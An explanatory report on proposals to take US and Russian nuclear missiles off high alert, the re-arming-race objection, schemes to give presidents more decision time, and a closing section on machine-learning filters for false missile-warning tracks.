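Even two and a half hours is about five times as long as a missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States, so almost any false alarm would be recognizable as false by then. Pinning a switch therefore works about as well as storing the warhead for catching false alarms. The extra weeks gained by removing warheads serve other purposes, such as making it harder to prepare a sudden attack in secret and keeping a rogue crew from launching.

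Under the 1997 plan, the United States would give up launch on warning. Blair and colleagues accepted this because six submarines with up to 576 warheads would remain hidden at sea. Opponents replied that making weapons slower to launch invites a race to re-arm.

Another weakness of the pins is that a president can have them removed early. If crews re-armed the missiles on the first day of a crisis, the delay would be gone for the rest of it, when false alarms are most dangerous in Barrett and colleagues' model. A pinned switch therefore protects much better against an unexpected alarm in a calm period than against one in a crisis that has been building for a week.

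### Later plans, and the delay Britain adopted alone

Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to work with Russia to take missiles off "hair-trigger alert". The pledge appeared on the White House website early in 2009 and disappeared within months. His administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy kept nearly all land-based missiles on alert, on the grounds that an enemy might attack before missiles taken off alert could be made ready again.

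Kristensen and McKinzie answered with a more gradual plan. Washington and Moscow would begin with talks, presidential statements and exchanges of military observers, and would leave a formal treaty until the end. In the first round of changes to their forces, the United States would take the warheads off two-thirds of its Minuteman IIIs, and Russia would do the same with all its SS-19s. Re-arming the missiles would take days to weeks. American warheads on alert would fall from 921 to 660, and Russian ones from 893 to 700. The SS-19s were aging and already due for retirement, so by Bailey and Barish's definition, removing their warheads would not have counted as de-alerting.

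In 2015 a commission led by General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, proposed a faster schedule. It was organized by Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. The two countries would drop launch on warning immediately, take 20% of their forces off alert within a year, and take the rest off within ten years. More than 75 former officials and commanders supported the proposal. *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, a critical reply in War on the Rocks, called the plan a stepping stone to total disarmament. Global Zero does want that, but a country could take its missiles off alert and still keep them permanently. In 2018 Global Zero suggested phasing out the Minuteman III and putting American submarines on 24 to 72 hours' notice.

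Taking the first 20% of a force off alert makes a mistaken launch smaller but hardly less likely, a limitation that supporters of partial steps like these rarely stress. A leader who believes a false warning can still launch the other 80%, and several hundred warheads would do nearly as much harm as a thousand. Most of the safety comes at the end, when no missile can fire promptly, or from dropping launch on warning at the start. Kristensen and McKinzie seem to accept this about their own first round, which they valued mainly as practice in verification.

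In 1998 the British government announced that the single missile submarine it keeps at sea would normally need several days' notice before firing. During the Cold War, the crew had to be ready within minutes. Britain adopted this delay without a treaty and asked for nothing in return. It gave up little by doing so, because all its nuclear missiles are on submarines, which have no deadline for firing.

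The same British review rejected storing the warheads ashore or ending continuous patrols. It argued that a government might then have to decide earlier and more hastily, because it would need to arm a submarine and send it to sea while a crisis was still developing. This is a good argument against any delay that forces leaders to start preparing sooner. Keeping a submarine at sea on several days' notice to fire avoids the problem, because the other side would not see it getting ready. But other countries also cannot confirm that the delay exists, and the government could presumably cancel it with a message to the submarine, so the delay protects Britain against its own haste but does little to reassure them.

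### What remains on alert in 2026

No American or Russian leader has carried out the central step of the 1997 plan, and in 2026 both countries still have missiles on high alert. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that about 1,940 warheads worldwide were ready for use at short notice, including 920 American and 890 Russian ones. Their estimate is too old to use as a current count, and the United States planned to cut its number to about 790 by 2018. But the American missiles on alert are still the Minuteman III and the Trident, the two types whose launch Blair and colleagues wanted to slow. The Minuteman silos have the same kind of safety switch that crews turned in 1991, so a president could probably take those missiles off alert within days.

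## The objection that slower weapons invite a re-arming race

Few officials doubt that technicians could make missiles slower to launch, which is called de-alerting. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, opponents most often object that this could lead to a re-arming race in the next crisis, with both sides hurrying to make their weapons ready because the first to finish gains an advantage. Much of the official analysis of this danger is secret, so Bailey and Barish's 1998 paper remains one of the more detailed public versions of the argument.

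### How a race would start

Bailey and Barish begin with the argument that a country deters an attack by convincing the attacker that enough of its weapons will survive to hit back. It can protect its ability to retaliate by using several types of weapon, hardening its silos, hiding its launchers or keeping its missiles ready to fire. Taking a silo missile off alert gives up the protection of being ready to fire, because an enemy can destroy the missile on the ground before crews re-arm it.

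The attacker would need some ready weapons. These might come from a hidden stock, from missiles it had promised to de-alert but hadn't, or from crews who re-armed faster than anyone expected. The temptation to strike would be greatest in a crisis, when the attacker expects the other side to start re-arming soon. Once both sides have started re-arming, neither knows whether the other will stop when its missiles are ready. Planners would foresee this and spend peacetime finding ways to re-arm faster. Bailey and Barish expect some of the saved time to come from cutting corners on safety and security.

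Leaders might also wait too long to re-arm. A president who knew that re-arming looks like preparation for an attack might put it off, and the missiles would deter nobody when the country most needed them. Bailey and Barish quote Senator Bob Smith, who concluded that de-alerting "should be considered a permanent act of disarmament". A race needs both sides to hurry, but the worst case for the United States would be to hesitate while Russia hurried.

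One practical worry is that missiles may develop faults when crews restore their power, much as light bulbs tend to fail when switched on. Another is that crews who never practice re-arming will make mistakes in a crisis, while regular practice costs money and exposes warheads to theft or sabotage in transit. Foreign inspectors might also look like "enemy agents" in a crisis, and restricting their access would probably make the crisis worse.

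De-alerting makes silo missiles more vulnerable to the first wave of an attack only if the president would otherwise launch them on warning. Bailey and Barish write that the United States keeps that option but doesn't rely on it. If the president waited out the attack, a missile with a pinned safety switch would be no more likely to be destroyed than an armed one. Keeping missiles on alert would still have some value, because those that survived the first wave could be fired before a second, and because an attacker couldn't be sure that the president would wait.

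An opinion piece from the Gatestone Institute, an advocacy group, has the same problem. It argues that no president has to launch quickly, because an attacker would need two warheads for each Minuteman silo and 30 to 40% of the missiles might still survive. It then warns that de-alerting would leave American forces "totally vulnerable", although pinning a switch to de-alert a missile doesn't weaken its silo.

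### Whether existing controls are enough

Bailey and Barish also think that de-alerting would solve a problem that hardly exists. They write that neither country's weapons can be fired by accident and that nobody can act on an illegitimate order. The American launch codes are in a safe that takes two people to open, each with part of the combination or key, and Russia requires three people. The weapons also have their own codes or mechanical locks. General Eugene Habiger, then head of Strategic Command, toured Russian storage sites in June 1998 and called the security "excellent".

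This is a reasonable answer to fears of a technical accident or a rogue crew. It doesn't address the danger that a president gives a valid order because of a false warning, since every lock would then open as designed. Bailey and Barish rely on the quality of the warning systems to prevent that, and their evidence for Russia's is mostly reassurance from Russian officers. Russia's defense minister, Igor Rodionov, had said in February 1997 that the country's missiles might soon become uncontrollable for lack of money. Other officials contradicted him at once, and he soon withdrew the remark. Bailey and Barish suggest that he may have been seeking a bigger budget, but the officers who denied any problem also had motives for what they said.

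If Russian command and control really was weak, Bailey and Barish would rather improve the information that leaders receive. They propose a hotline between the top military commanders, more visits by officers and advance notice of satellite launches. All of these could help with false alarms without slowing any weapon.

### A race between two countries

An example with invented numbers shows when a country would benefit from re-arming first. Countries A and B each have 100 silo missiles off alert. Crews on each side can re-arm ten missiles an hour, so each country needs ten hours to re-arm them all. A starts in secret, and B notices nothing for three and a half hours. After three hours A has 30 missiles ready and fires them all, and they land half an hour later. Each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

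Suppose first that every missile carries ten warheads. A's 30 missiles deliver 300, or three for each of B's silos. The chance that a silo survives all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. B keeps less than one missile on average, with a 45% chance of keeping none, while A still has 70 missiles to re-arm. In this case starting early gives A a large advantage, and B would have the same reason to start early against A.

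With one warhead on each missile, the same 30 missiles destroy only 24 silos. Striking first leaves A with 70 missiles and B with 76, so A ends up behind.

Suppose each missile again carries ten warheads, but B also has four submarines at sea with 80 warheads each. The submarines are off alert too and need a day to get ready, but A can't find them. A's attack on the silos still succeeds, and a day later B can fire 320 warheads at A's cities.

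| B's forces | Warheads A fires | Silo missiles B loses | Warheads B has left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 silo missiles with ten warheads each | 300 | About 99 | 8 |
| 100 silo missiles with one warhead each | 30 | 24 | 76 |
| 100 silo missiles with ten warheads each, plus four submarines at sea | 300 | About 99 | 328 |

Faster crews can give A a lead without secrecy. If both countries start openly but B's crews manage only five missiles an hour, after three hours A has 30 ready and B has 15. If A attacked, B could save its 15 only by firing them before A's warheads arrived. B's leaders would be back to launching on warning, in the middle of a crisis and with most of their force still unready. This may be the most worrying form of the race because it brings back the danger that de-alerting was supposed to remove.

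The time a country needs to re-arm therefore matters mainly for weapons that an enemy can find and destroy. A submarine in the deep ocean, or a missile truck hidden in a forest, can take an hour or a day to re-arm without becoming much more vulnerable. Bailey and Barish partly accept this, saying that de-alerted forces become inviting targets when they "are not survivable" and that submarines are the American weapons most likely to survive. But they don't want to depend on submarines alone. Under the START II treaty, as few as eight of 14 might be at sea at any time, with the others exposed at two bases, and somebody may eventually find a way to track submarines underwater. An attack might also kill the leaders who would send the submarines their orders.

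### Blair's design for a force with nothing to gain by racing

Bruce Blair, who had helped write the 1997 plan, answered the objection with new co-authors, including Victor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, and two other retired Russian officers. *Smaller and Safer* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2010) presented the idea in plain language, and *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011) contained the calculations.

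They divided each country's arsenal into two groups. The "first echelon" consists of equal numbers of single-warhead silo missiles that crews could make ready within hours. The "second echelon" holds most of the rest, including submarines, truck-mounted missiles and silo missiles with several warheads, and would take days to weeks to make ready, or weeks to months in the 2010 version. In normal times these weapons would be easy to destroy, because the submarines would be in port and the trucks in their garrisons.

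Blair and colleagues' plan relies on silos for everyday deterrence, even though submarines are much easier to hide. They wanted the two forces to be as alike as possible, and they thought Russia would never accept a plan that depended on submarines at sea, because its own would be at greater risk from the other side's navy. Single-warhead missiles in silos are also a poor weapon for a surprise attack because, as the example above shows, an attacker uses up one missile on each silo and fails to destroy some of them.

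The calculation starts with the chance that one warhead destroys one silo:

reliability × (1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)).

R is the distance within which the explosion can destroy a silo, and C is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. For a typical American warhead, R is about 250 meters and C about 110. With 85% reliability, the chance of destroying a Russian silo is about 83%, so about 17% of silos survive. Russian warheads are more powerful but less accurate. If R and C are both 300 meters and reliability is the same, the chance of destroying a silo falls to about 43%.

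Nobody outside the two governments knows the true values, so Blair and colleagues used a Monte Carlo method. Their computer picked each value at random from a plausible range, used chance to decide which silos survived, and repeated the simulated war 100 times. On average, a Russian silo had an 18% chance of surviving and an American one 52%. They argue that the spread of results matters as much as the average, because a real war would happen only once and the attacker would have to live with the result.

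| Missiles in each country's first echelon | Russian missiles left after an American attack: lowest, average, highest | American missiles left after a Russian attack: lowest, average, highest |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46, 91, 141 | 138, 260, 360 |
| 100 | 6, 18, 31 | 17, 54, 82 |
| 50 | 3, 9, 19 | 8, 26, 43 |
| 10 | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 5, 10 |

Blair and colleagues assume that the certain loss of ten cities would deter any rational attacker. By that standard, about 100 missiles each would be enough for the United States and Russia. Very small forces are risky because, with only ten missiles each, the United States would have a 14% chance of destroying all of Russia's.

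Blair and colleagues then added the second echelon, the slower weapons. The attacker readies its own and fires them at the victim's while the victim's crews are still preparing them. With 1,000 warheads per country, 150 in the first echelon, average Russian retaliation ranged from 34 to 106 warheads, depending on how many of the slower weapons escaped or survived. The American range was 78 to 165. They concluded that neither country would gain by re-arming first.

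### What the result depends on

The argument depends heavily on the ten-city standard. According to *Smaller and Safer*, the officials who set the limits in the 2010 New START treaty assumed that stable deterrence required the ability to hit 150 to 300 urban targets. By that measure, even 500 Russian missiles would be too few, because only 91 would survive on average. Ten cities seems closer to what would restrain a leader in calm times. Kristensen and McKinzie estimate that 37 Russian warheads, the number likely to survive if all of today's forces were off alert, could cause more than 115 million American casualties.

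A leader who believes that war is about to start faces a different choice. In the model, an American president who expects 100 Russian warheads could reduce them to about 18 by attacking first. That would still be a catastrophe, but it might look better than waiting. Blair and colleagues make a good case that nobody would gain by starting a war out of the blue. Their argument is weaker when two frightened governments each think the other is about to fire, the situation that worries Bailey and Barish.

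The result also depends on each silo facing only one warhead. Under the 1,000-warhead plan, the American second echelon would include 120 Minuteman missiles with two warheads each. If the United States secretly readied 75 of them, it could aim a second warhead at each of Russia's 150 first-echelon silos, reducing the average number of survivors from 27 to about five. Blair and colleagues assume that each country could watch the other's second echelon closely enough to prevent this, but Bailey and Barish consider it virtually impossible to verify that missiles with pinned switches or missing batteries are really disabled. Verification is probably the most important issue in the two papers.

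Missile defense creates a similar problem. Blair and colleagues assumed the United States had better interceptors than they thought likely and tested them against a Russian first echelon of 150 missiles. With 100 interceptors and five decoys for each Russian warhead, an average of about 11 warheads got through, and none did in two of the 100 runs. Without decoys, the average was four.

Blair and colleagues' calculations barely cover the re-arming race. They could not work out how many second-echelon weapons would be ready before an attack reached them, so they tried chances of 0, 5 and 10%. They did not model leaders misreading the other side's actions. The silo survival figures also leave out the crews, who might have to drive through fallout to re-arm the surviving missiles.

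Kristensen and McKinzie also reply that the United States and Russia would race even with today's forces. In a crisis, both plan to send more submarines to sea, load more weapons and disperse their bombers or mobile missiles, and each could mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. Kristensen and McKinzie therefore call the re-arming race a "straw man" and say that it is just as destabilizing now as it would be with de-alerted forces. They are right that the danger already exists, but a race is less destabilizing now, because a country that falls behind still has hundreds of warheads it can launch at once, so its rival gains less from being ahead.

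They also say that Bailey and Barish appear to assume that only the United States would de-alert. That is not quite fair, because the 1998 paper includes a case in which Russia agrees to de-alert and then cheats.

### What governments decided

American administrations have consistently sided with the critics. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, warned in 1998 that weakening the stability of the force for this purpose would be "unwise in the extreme", as Brown and Lewis recount. In April 1999 Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that inspectors could not verify many of the proposed measures. He said those they could verify, such as removing warheads, were dangerous because reversing them might "set off a dangerous chain of events". The dilemma is real, because satellites that can detect the removal of warheads can also detect their return. But Blair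 and colleagues count this visibility as an advantage, because neither country could get far ahead in secret.

George W. Bush promised during his 2000 campaign to take as many weapons as possible off high alert. His administration's review of nuclear policy then concluded that American forces were not on a "hair trigger". The same review put warheads into a reserve from which they would take weeks, months or years to return to service. Officials evidently accepted delay for some weapons as long as others could still be launched quickly.

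Obama's *Nuclear Posture Review* of April 2010 gave the best-known official verdict on this objection. It considered reducing alert rates for land-based missiles and the number of submarines kept at sea, but concluded that such steps could reduce stability in a crisis by "giving an adversary the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". Alert levels therefore stayed as they were. The review still accepted that mistaken launches were a danger, and it called for giving the president as much time as possible to decide.

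The objection is strong against keeping more submarines in port, where they would be exposed to attack. It is weaker against pinning the switches on silo missiles while the submarines remain at sea, because that would not affect most of the force that could survive an attack. In May 2012 the Pentagon told Congress that even a large increase in Russian nuclear forces would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to retaliate, mainly because of those submarines. It is hard to see how an enemy could gain much by attacking a few hundred silos before crews re-armed the missiles.

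Another argument for keeping missiles on alert does not depend on a re-arming race. Keith Payne, who had helped design Bush's nuclear policy, told Congress in 2012 that a land-based missile gives the president "the most time to consider options" because it is prompt. This resembles the British worry that slow weapons force early decisions, but most of the pressure to decide quickly comes from the vulnerability of the silos.

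### How the balance has changed by 2026

Obama's planners expected "a relatively benign nuclear threat environment", according to the AEI think-tank study *To Deter and Assure*, but they still kept the missiles on alert. Conditions for the kind of agreement Blair and colleagues proposed have since worsened.

New START expired in February 2026, ending each country's legal right to inspect the other's missiles. Inspections had already stopped in 2020. The two-echelon plan needs more checking than New START provided, because each country must know that the other's fast missiles carry one warhead and that its slow ones are still slow. Russia's arsenal is also far above the proposed limit of 1,000 warheads. AFPC's *Defense Dossier* (2026) reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, put it at 4,600 weapons earlier in the year, including 2,600 strategic ones.

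China was a minor concern in 2010, though Blair and colleagues already found it hard to imagine the United States and Russia going below 1,000 warheads while China was building up. Since then China has built roughly 300 new missile silos. A third large force could change the calculation, which is based on one attacking missile per silo. If Russia and China each fired 100 single-warhead missiles at 100 American silos, and Chinese warheads were as accurate as Russian ones, about 27 American missiles would survive, compared with 52 after an attack by one country. That is still above the ten-city standard. But a country that used up its missiles against one rival would have few left to deter the other, which might make all three more cautious. Blair and colleagues left open whether a balance among several countries would be stable, and the question has become much more pressing.

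New American guidance could make a re-arming race more or less likely. In August 2026 the Pentagon was planning to emphasize limited nuclear strikes more, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). It might put less emphasis on "damage limitation", which includes destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Damage limitation is the main reason for a frightened leader to strike first in a re-arming race, so Russian and Chinese leaders would be less anxious to re-arm quickly if the United States credibly moved away from it. But relying more on limited strikes might create more crises in which they start re-arming. Blair and colleagues' model is of little help here because it leaves out a limited nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which they considered unrealistic.

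The changes matter less for the simpler step of slowing American silo missiles while keeping submarines hidden at sea. The Quincy Institute's *Achieving a Safer U.S. Nuclear Posture* still recommends taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and cutting deployed strategic warheads to about 1,000. More Russian and Chinese warheads would let an attacker destroy more silos but would not help it find the submarines. A breakthrough in tracking submarines would do more to revive the objection than several hundred new Chinese silos would.

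## Proposals to give the president more time to decide

A country whose submarines would survive an attack could escape the thirty-minute deadline by giving the president good reasons not to use its missiles at once. Brown and Lewis call this putting time on the clock instead of lengthening the fuse. The missiles would stay on alert, so there would be no risk of a race to re-arm them. But a president who waits has to survive the first strike, or leave behind someone who can give the order and a network to send it over.

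### An order that takes effect hours later

The most specific proposal is in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019), by a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He argues that people wrongly assume a president can only launch immediately or do nothing. Having watched many exercises, he thinks a president would very probably be uncertain in the few minutes available. He proposes adding another option, called "decide under attack".

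Under one proposal, the president would order a retaliatory strike that begins a few hours later, using submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off right away, and any land-based missiles that survived. The delay is much longer than a missile's flight, so it would be clear by then whether warheads had landed. If none had, the president would cancel the strike. If the attack was real and had killed the president, the forces would carry out the order. A president who survived with working communications could change the order, for example after learning how large the attack had been.

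| President's choice | The warning is false | The attack is real, and the president and communications survive | The attack is real, and the president or communications are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Nuclear war by mistake | Retaliation that nobody can change | Retaliation |
| Wait without giving an order | No launch | Retaliation with surviving weapons, if the president chooses it | Perhaps no retaliation |
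| Give a delayed order | No launch, if the cancellation gets through | Retaliation with surviving weapons, which the president can change or cancel | Retaliation with surviving weapons |

The idea is clever because a president would mainly need to cancel the order after a false warning, when the communications network would be undamaged. Winnefeld expects deterrence to survive because an enemy that hoped to prevent retaliation by killing the president would gain nothing if the president had already given the order. He wants adversaries to know about the option. A president who was certain of an attack could still launch immediately.

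Winnefeld distinguishes the option from Russia's reported "Dead Hand", which he describes as automated. The Soviet Union deployed that system, Perimeter, in 1985. According to Brown and Lewis, it was semi-automatic and used rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Under Winnefeld's plan, a person always makes the decision. But once the president has given the order, silence leads to a launch, which it normally would not.

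Bombers already offer some of this flexibility, since commanders can recall them. Winnefeld replies that they carry only a small part of the arsenal, are rarely on alert and might lose contact with their commanders. Another objection is that land-based missiles would become pointless if most of them were destroyed in their silos during the delay. He would keep them for immediate launches and as a backup in case the other weapons had a technical fault.

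Winnefeld admits that the plan could cause a nuclear war if a president gave a delayed order on a false warning and it could not be canceled, either because the whole command network failed in peacetime or because the president became incapacitated with no successor at hand. He considers this combination extremely unlikely. However, a president who can cancel an order may be more willing to give one. As an invented example, suppose that during a serious false warning the plan cuts the chance of an immediate launch from 2% to 1%, and a president would give the delayed order half the time. If c is the chance that cancellation fails, delayed orders add a risk of 0.5 × c, so the plan makes a mistaken launch less likely only if c is below 2%. A working peacetime network could probably meet that standard.

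### The study Congress ordered

Congress had already asked for a broader study. The House wanted one on reducing the role of launch under attack, but after negotiations with the Senate, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 asked instead about ways to give the president more time. The Pentagon gave the work to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center. Chambers, Warden and colleagues reported the results in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* in June 2019, three months before Winnefeld's article. They did not consider a delayed order like his. They interviewed 33 experts, held a workshop and ran two tabletop exercises. The interviewees had mostly worked on nuclear policy or operations, and Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective.

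The study distinguishes decisions that a president must make in minutes from those that allow hours or days. A president would have only minutes if Russia tried to destroy most American nuclear forces at once, which the study considers the least likely case. It considers an enemy's use of a nuclear weapon in a regional war more likely. The president might then have hours or days to respond, but waiting could give the enemy time to fire again or secure captured territory. A decision to destroy North Korea's missiles before they launched might allow anywhere from minutes to days. Much of the public debate is about decisions made in minutes, while several of the study's options help mainly with slower ones.

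| Option | How it could help | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for signs that an enemy is preparing nuclear weapons | Planning starts before any missile flies | Takes intelligence staff from other work, and they may read too much into what they see |
| Better missile-warning sensors | The president has a better chance of getting away | Expensive, and even perfect detection adds only seconds or minutes |
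| Faster assessment after a nuclear strike | Leaves more time to choose a response | The information comes from many sources and is hard to keep current |
| A visual display for the president | The president understands the situation sooner | The data may be unreliable or late, and the picture too simple or too complex |
| A crisis handbook | Agencies agree in advance on who does what | Staff time |
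| Clearer procedures for emergency calls | The president gets short, plain advice | A poor script could push the president toward launching |
| Exercises for senior advisers | They don't have to learn the system in a crisis | Hard to schedule, and leaks about a poor performance could weaken deterrence |
| Better links between the president and advisers | They can confer from anywhere | Equipment that works during a nuclear war can be expensive |
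| Forces that are harder to destroy, such as mobile land-based missiles | The president loses less by waiting | Mobile missiles are costly and politically unpopular |
| Fast non-nuclear weapons | The president can hit some urgent targets without nuclear weapons | Rivals may build more nuclear weapons in response |
| Communications that survive an attack | The president can wait and still give orders | Competes for money with other command systems |
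| Giving up prompt launch | Removes the rushed decision | Weakens deterrence and, if weapons come off alert, could start a re-arming race |

Chambers and colleagues rejected the last option. They argued that Russia is less likely to attack if it cannot count on American missiles still being in their silos. They also noted that officers had identified every past false warning before a president faced a decision to launch. That record is reassuring, although in Gates's account Brzezinski was one minute away from calling Carter.

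They judged that better procedures and better-prepared advisers would bring the most benefit for the least money. Few senior officials had much experience of the system, since most had paid little attention to their role in nuclear decisions after the Cold War. One suggestion was to have a former elected official play the president in exercises, so that staff would have to explain the options to someone who thinks like a politician. An official who has attended only one exercise may rely too heavily on it in a real crisis.

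Rehearsal can save a minute of explanation, but it does not speed up the detection of a missile. Its larger benefit may be to counter the bias toward launching that General Butler described. Chambers and colleagues wanted procedures that never press the president to decide. They reported some progress, with more conversational scripts for emergency calls and training that focused less heavily on a massive attack. A president who has practiced saying "wait" is probably more likely to say it when a warning is real or seems to be.

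### Ford's case for making a quick launch less attractive

Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, had tried to break the deadlock over de-alerting nine years earlier in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010). He divided nuclear dangers into two types. "Type A" risks are those of deliberate use, such as an enemy deciding that it could win by striking first. "Type B" risks are those of inadvertent use, such as a launch on a false alarm. Weapons that are easy to fire help with deterrence but make mistakes more likely, and locking them away has the opposite effect. Ford thought neither risk could be eliminated without making the other much worse.

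Ford also noticed that supporters of de-alerting worry about the minutes between a warning and the expected impact, while skeptics worry about the days or weeks of a growing crisis, and how long a leader can hold off before doing something that looks like preparation for war. De-alerting gives a leader more time to respond to a warning but may reduce how long they can hold off in a crisis. Ford compared a re-arming race to 1914, when Germany's war plan required it to move before Russia had finished mobilizing.

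Ford proposed keeping the ability to launch on warning while reducing the reasons to use it. *Nuclear "De-Alerting" and Effective Decision Time* (Ford, 2010), a talk based on the paper, describes the aim as giving leaders more workable options after the time when enemy warheads were expected to land. This required communications that could survive an attack. He also supported missile defense, because a president who could shoot down one or two missiles would have less reason to launch in response to something like the Norwegian rocket of 1995. A large attack would overwhelm the interceptors, and a defense good enough to stop one might tempt its owner to strike first, so missile defense works best for this purpose when it is limited.

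Better information could also help. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials told Moscow over a permanent message link that the sudden US security alert was not aimed at Russia. The two governments also planned a pair of satellites that would send warning data directly to both. Their data would have been more useful than a phone call, because a president might not believe a Russian denial during a suspected Russian attack. The Pentagon stopped requesting money for the satellites in 2004. Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in 2000 to set up a joint warning center, but disputes over issues such as legal liability for American contractors held it up.

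Ford's most general point was that better relations give a leader more usable time even if the weapons stay exactly as they are. He drew on Bruce Blair's description of how commanders combine a sensor report with what they already believe about the chance of war. In terms of odds,

odds of attack after the report = odds before it × how many times likelier the report is in a real attack than in a false alarm.

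Suppose a report is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than when there is none. If the odds of an attack were one to a million before the report, they rise to one to a thousand, and an officer has good reason to wait for more evidence. If a crisis had already raised the odds to one to a thousand, the same report makes them even. Lower tension is therefore a safeguard, but a president loses it in a crisis, when it is most needed.

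Ford was more doubtful about a proposal to put radio-controlled self-destruct devices on missiles so that a president could call off an attack after launch. An enemy would try to steal or imitate the destruct signal. The target country might also see the missiles coming and fire back before the president destroyed them.

### What has to survive the first strike

These proposals depend on whether anyone could still command the forces after an attack. Blair argued that fragile communications, more than vulnerable missiles, made it impossible in practice for either superpower to wait. He estimated that in the early 1970s, at least twice as many American weapons would have survived an attack as leaders could still have controlled. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger conceded in 1983 that earlier analysis had been "blind" to the problem. The Navy's planned Sanguine system would have sent messages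 to submerged submarines from buried transmitters, but the government canceled it as Soviet warheads multiplied.

Ford hoped that smaller arsenals had made the problem solvable. American war plans reportedly listed about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 and only 2,500 a decade later. His argument is fair for attacks on the whole country but weaker for attacks on command posts and ground stations, because an enemy needs far fewer warheads to hit those than to hit hundreds of silos. Cyberattacks can also do some of the damage. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that China and Russia had developed ways to disrupt or destroy American warning and communications satellites.

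Winnefeld's option handles the loss of the president better than waiting does, as long as the president has already given the order. But the warning system of 2019 was poorly equipped to detect cruise missiles or fast maneuvering weapons. If one of these hit Washington without warning, the president might not have given an order. The law sets a line of succession, but someone would still have to find the successor and connect them to the forces.

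He also assumes peacetime in his reassuring estimate. Chambers and colleagues think a president would most likely face a nuclear decision well into a conventional war, with the enemy already attacking networks that carry both ordinary and nuclear messages. A cyberattack might both cause a false warning and block the cancellation. In the earlier example, c could then rise well above 2%. If a real but limited strike killed the president, a delayed order for massive retaliation would still go ahead, with nobody left to scale it down. Planners could reduce this risk by attaching the delay only to a smaller strike, though this would weaken deterrence somewhat.

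Brown and Lewis propose planning to withhold retaliation for days. Their plan leaves no standing order behind, so leaders and communications would have to survive much longer. Rehearsal helps only if the people who rehearsed survive, which is a reason to train likely successors as well as advisers. Missile defense could protect Washington from a few warheads but not from a major attack. Of the measures in the study and Ford's paper, sturdier communications address the problem of survival most directly, and they also make a delayed order easier to cancel.

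A president could instead authorize commanders to retaliate if contact with Washington is lost. This would discourage an enemy from attacking the leadership, but it would also let more people start a nuclear war. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes the American command system as a series of compromises between such risks. None of the proposals above removes this trade-off, although a delayed order at least leaves the initial decision with the president.

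### What the United States had adopted by 2026

The clearest progress is on rehearsal. The U.S. Code now requires the Pentagon's top policy official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to take part in Strategic Command's annual nuclear exercises from fiscal 2022 to 2032. It encourages, but does not require, the national security adviser to attend in even-numbered years and the deputy adviser in odd-numbered years. According to FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 499b*, an official report on each exercise must describe any flaws the exercise revealed in how senior leaders make decisions, and state whether the president received a briefing. A briefing is a poor substitute for practice, since the president would have to make the decision.

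Work on communications is further from complete. In 2018 the Pentagon put the head of Strategic Command in charge of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), after decades of divided responsibility. In January 2021 Congress ordered a plan for acting on the first annual review of the system's cyber defenses, under a provision reproduced in the U.S. Code. But in September 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank, still listed NC3 among the systems the United States must replace.

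The government has not chosen mobile land-based missiles, which the Obama administration considered before deciding simply to replace the Minuteman III. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* reports that work on a prototype silo for the replacement, called Sentinel, began in Utah in February 2026, and that the first test flight is planned for 2027. Chambers and colleagues had advised keeping the option of a mobile version in case the silos came to look too vulnerable.

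No administration appears to have adopted Winnefeld's delayed order, though war plans are secret and could contain something like it. The joint warning center with Russia never opened, and Brown and Lewis write that Obama's attempt to revive the idea had little success. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that there would be no formal nuclear posture review and praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reported that a narrower review of nuclear forces was still under way in September. The review's planned emphasis on limited strikes would give a president more choices but not necessarily more time.

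Prompt launch has also remained an option. Official guidance quoted in War on the Rocks lists decision time as one reason for keeping it, an argument similar to the one Keith Payne made to Congress in 2012. A fast missile gives the president a few extra minutes at most, while a president willing to lose the silos gains hours, provided the order can still get through.

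## AI in missile warning

Supporters of AI in missile warning hope it will give the president more time to decide by speeding up the early stage, when crews sort real launches from false ones. The United States has used simple software of this kind for years. Most of the systems its military described between 2024 and 2026 were still in development or had not progressed past a request for bids.

### What is in service and what is planned

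The best-documented project deals with false tracks, which are satellite detections that look like missiles but aren't. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That implies only about five real events a month. A manager at the contractor Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that more sensitive satellite sensors produce more false tracks. Northrop's machine-learning software judges each track by features such as speed, motion and altitude. A trial on more than 100,000 tracks showed that the software could remove 80% of the false ones without losing a real event.

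Crews would then have about 43 events a day to review instead of more than 200, though there would still be about 240 false events for every real one. The claim that the filter lost no real events is weaker than it sounds. If the trial had the same mix as normal operations, it contained only about 83 real events, and a filter that discards one real event in 28 would still have a 5% chance of keeping all 83. The developers may have used more real tracks, but a trial of this size is unlikely to prove the much lower loss rate that a warning system needs.

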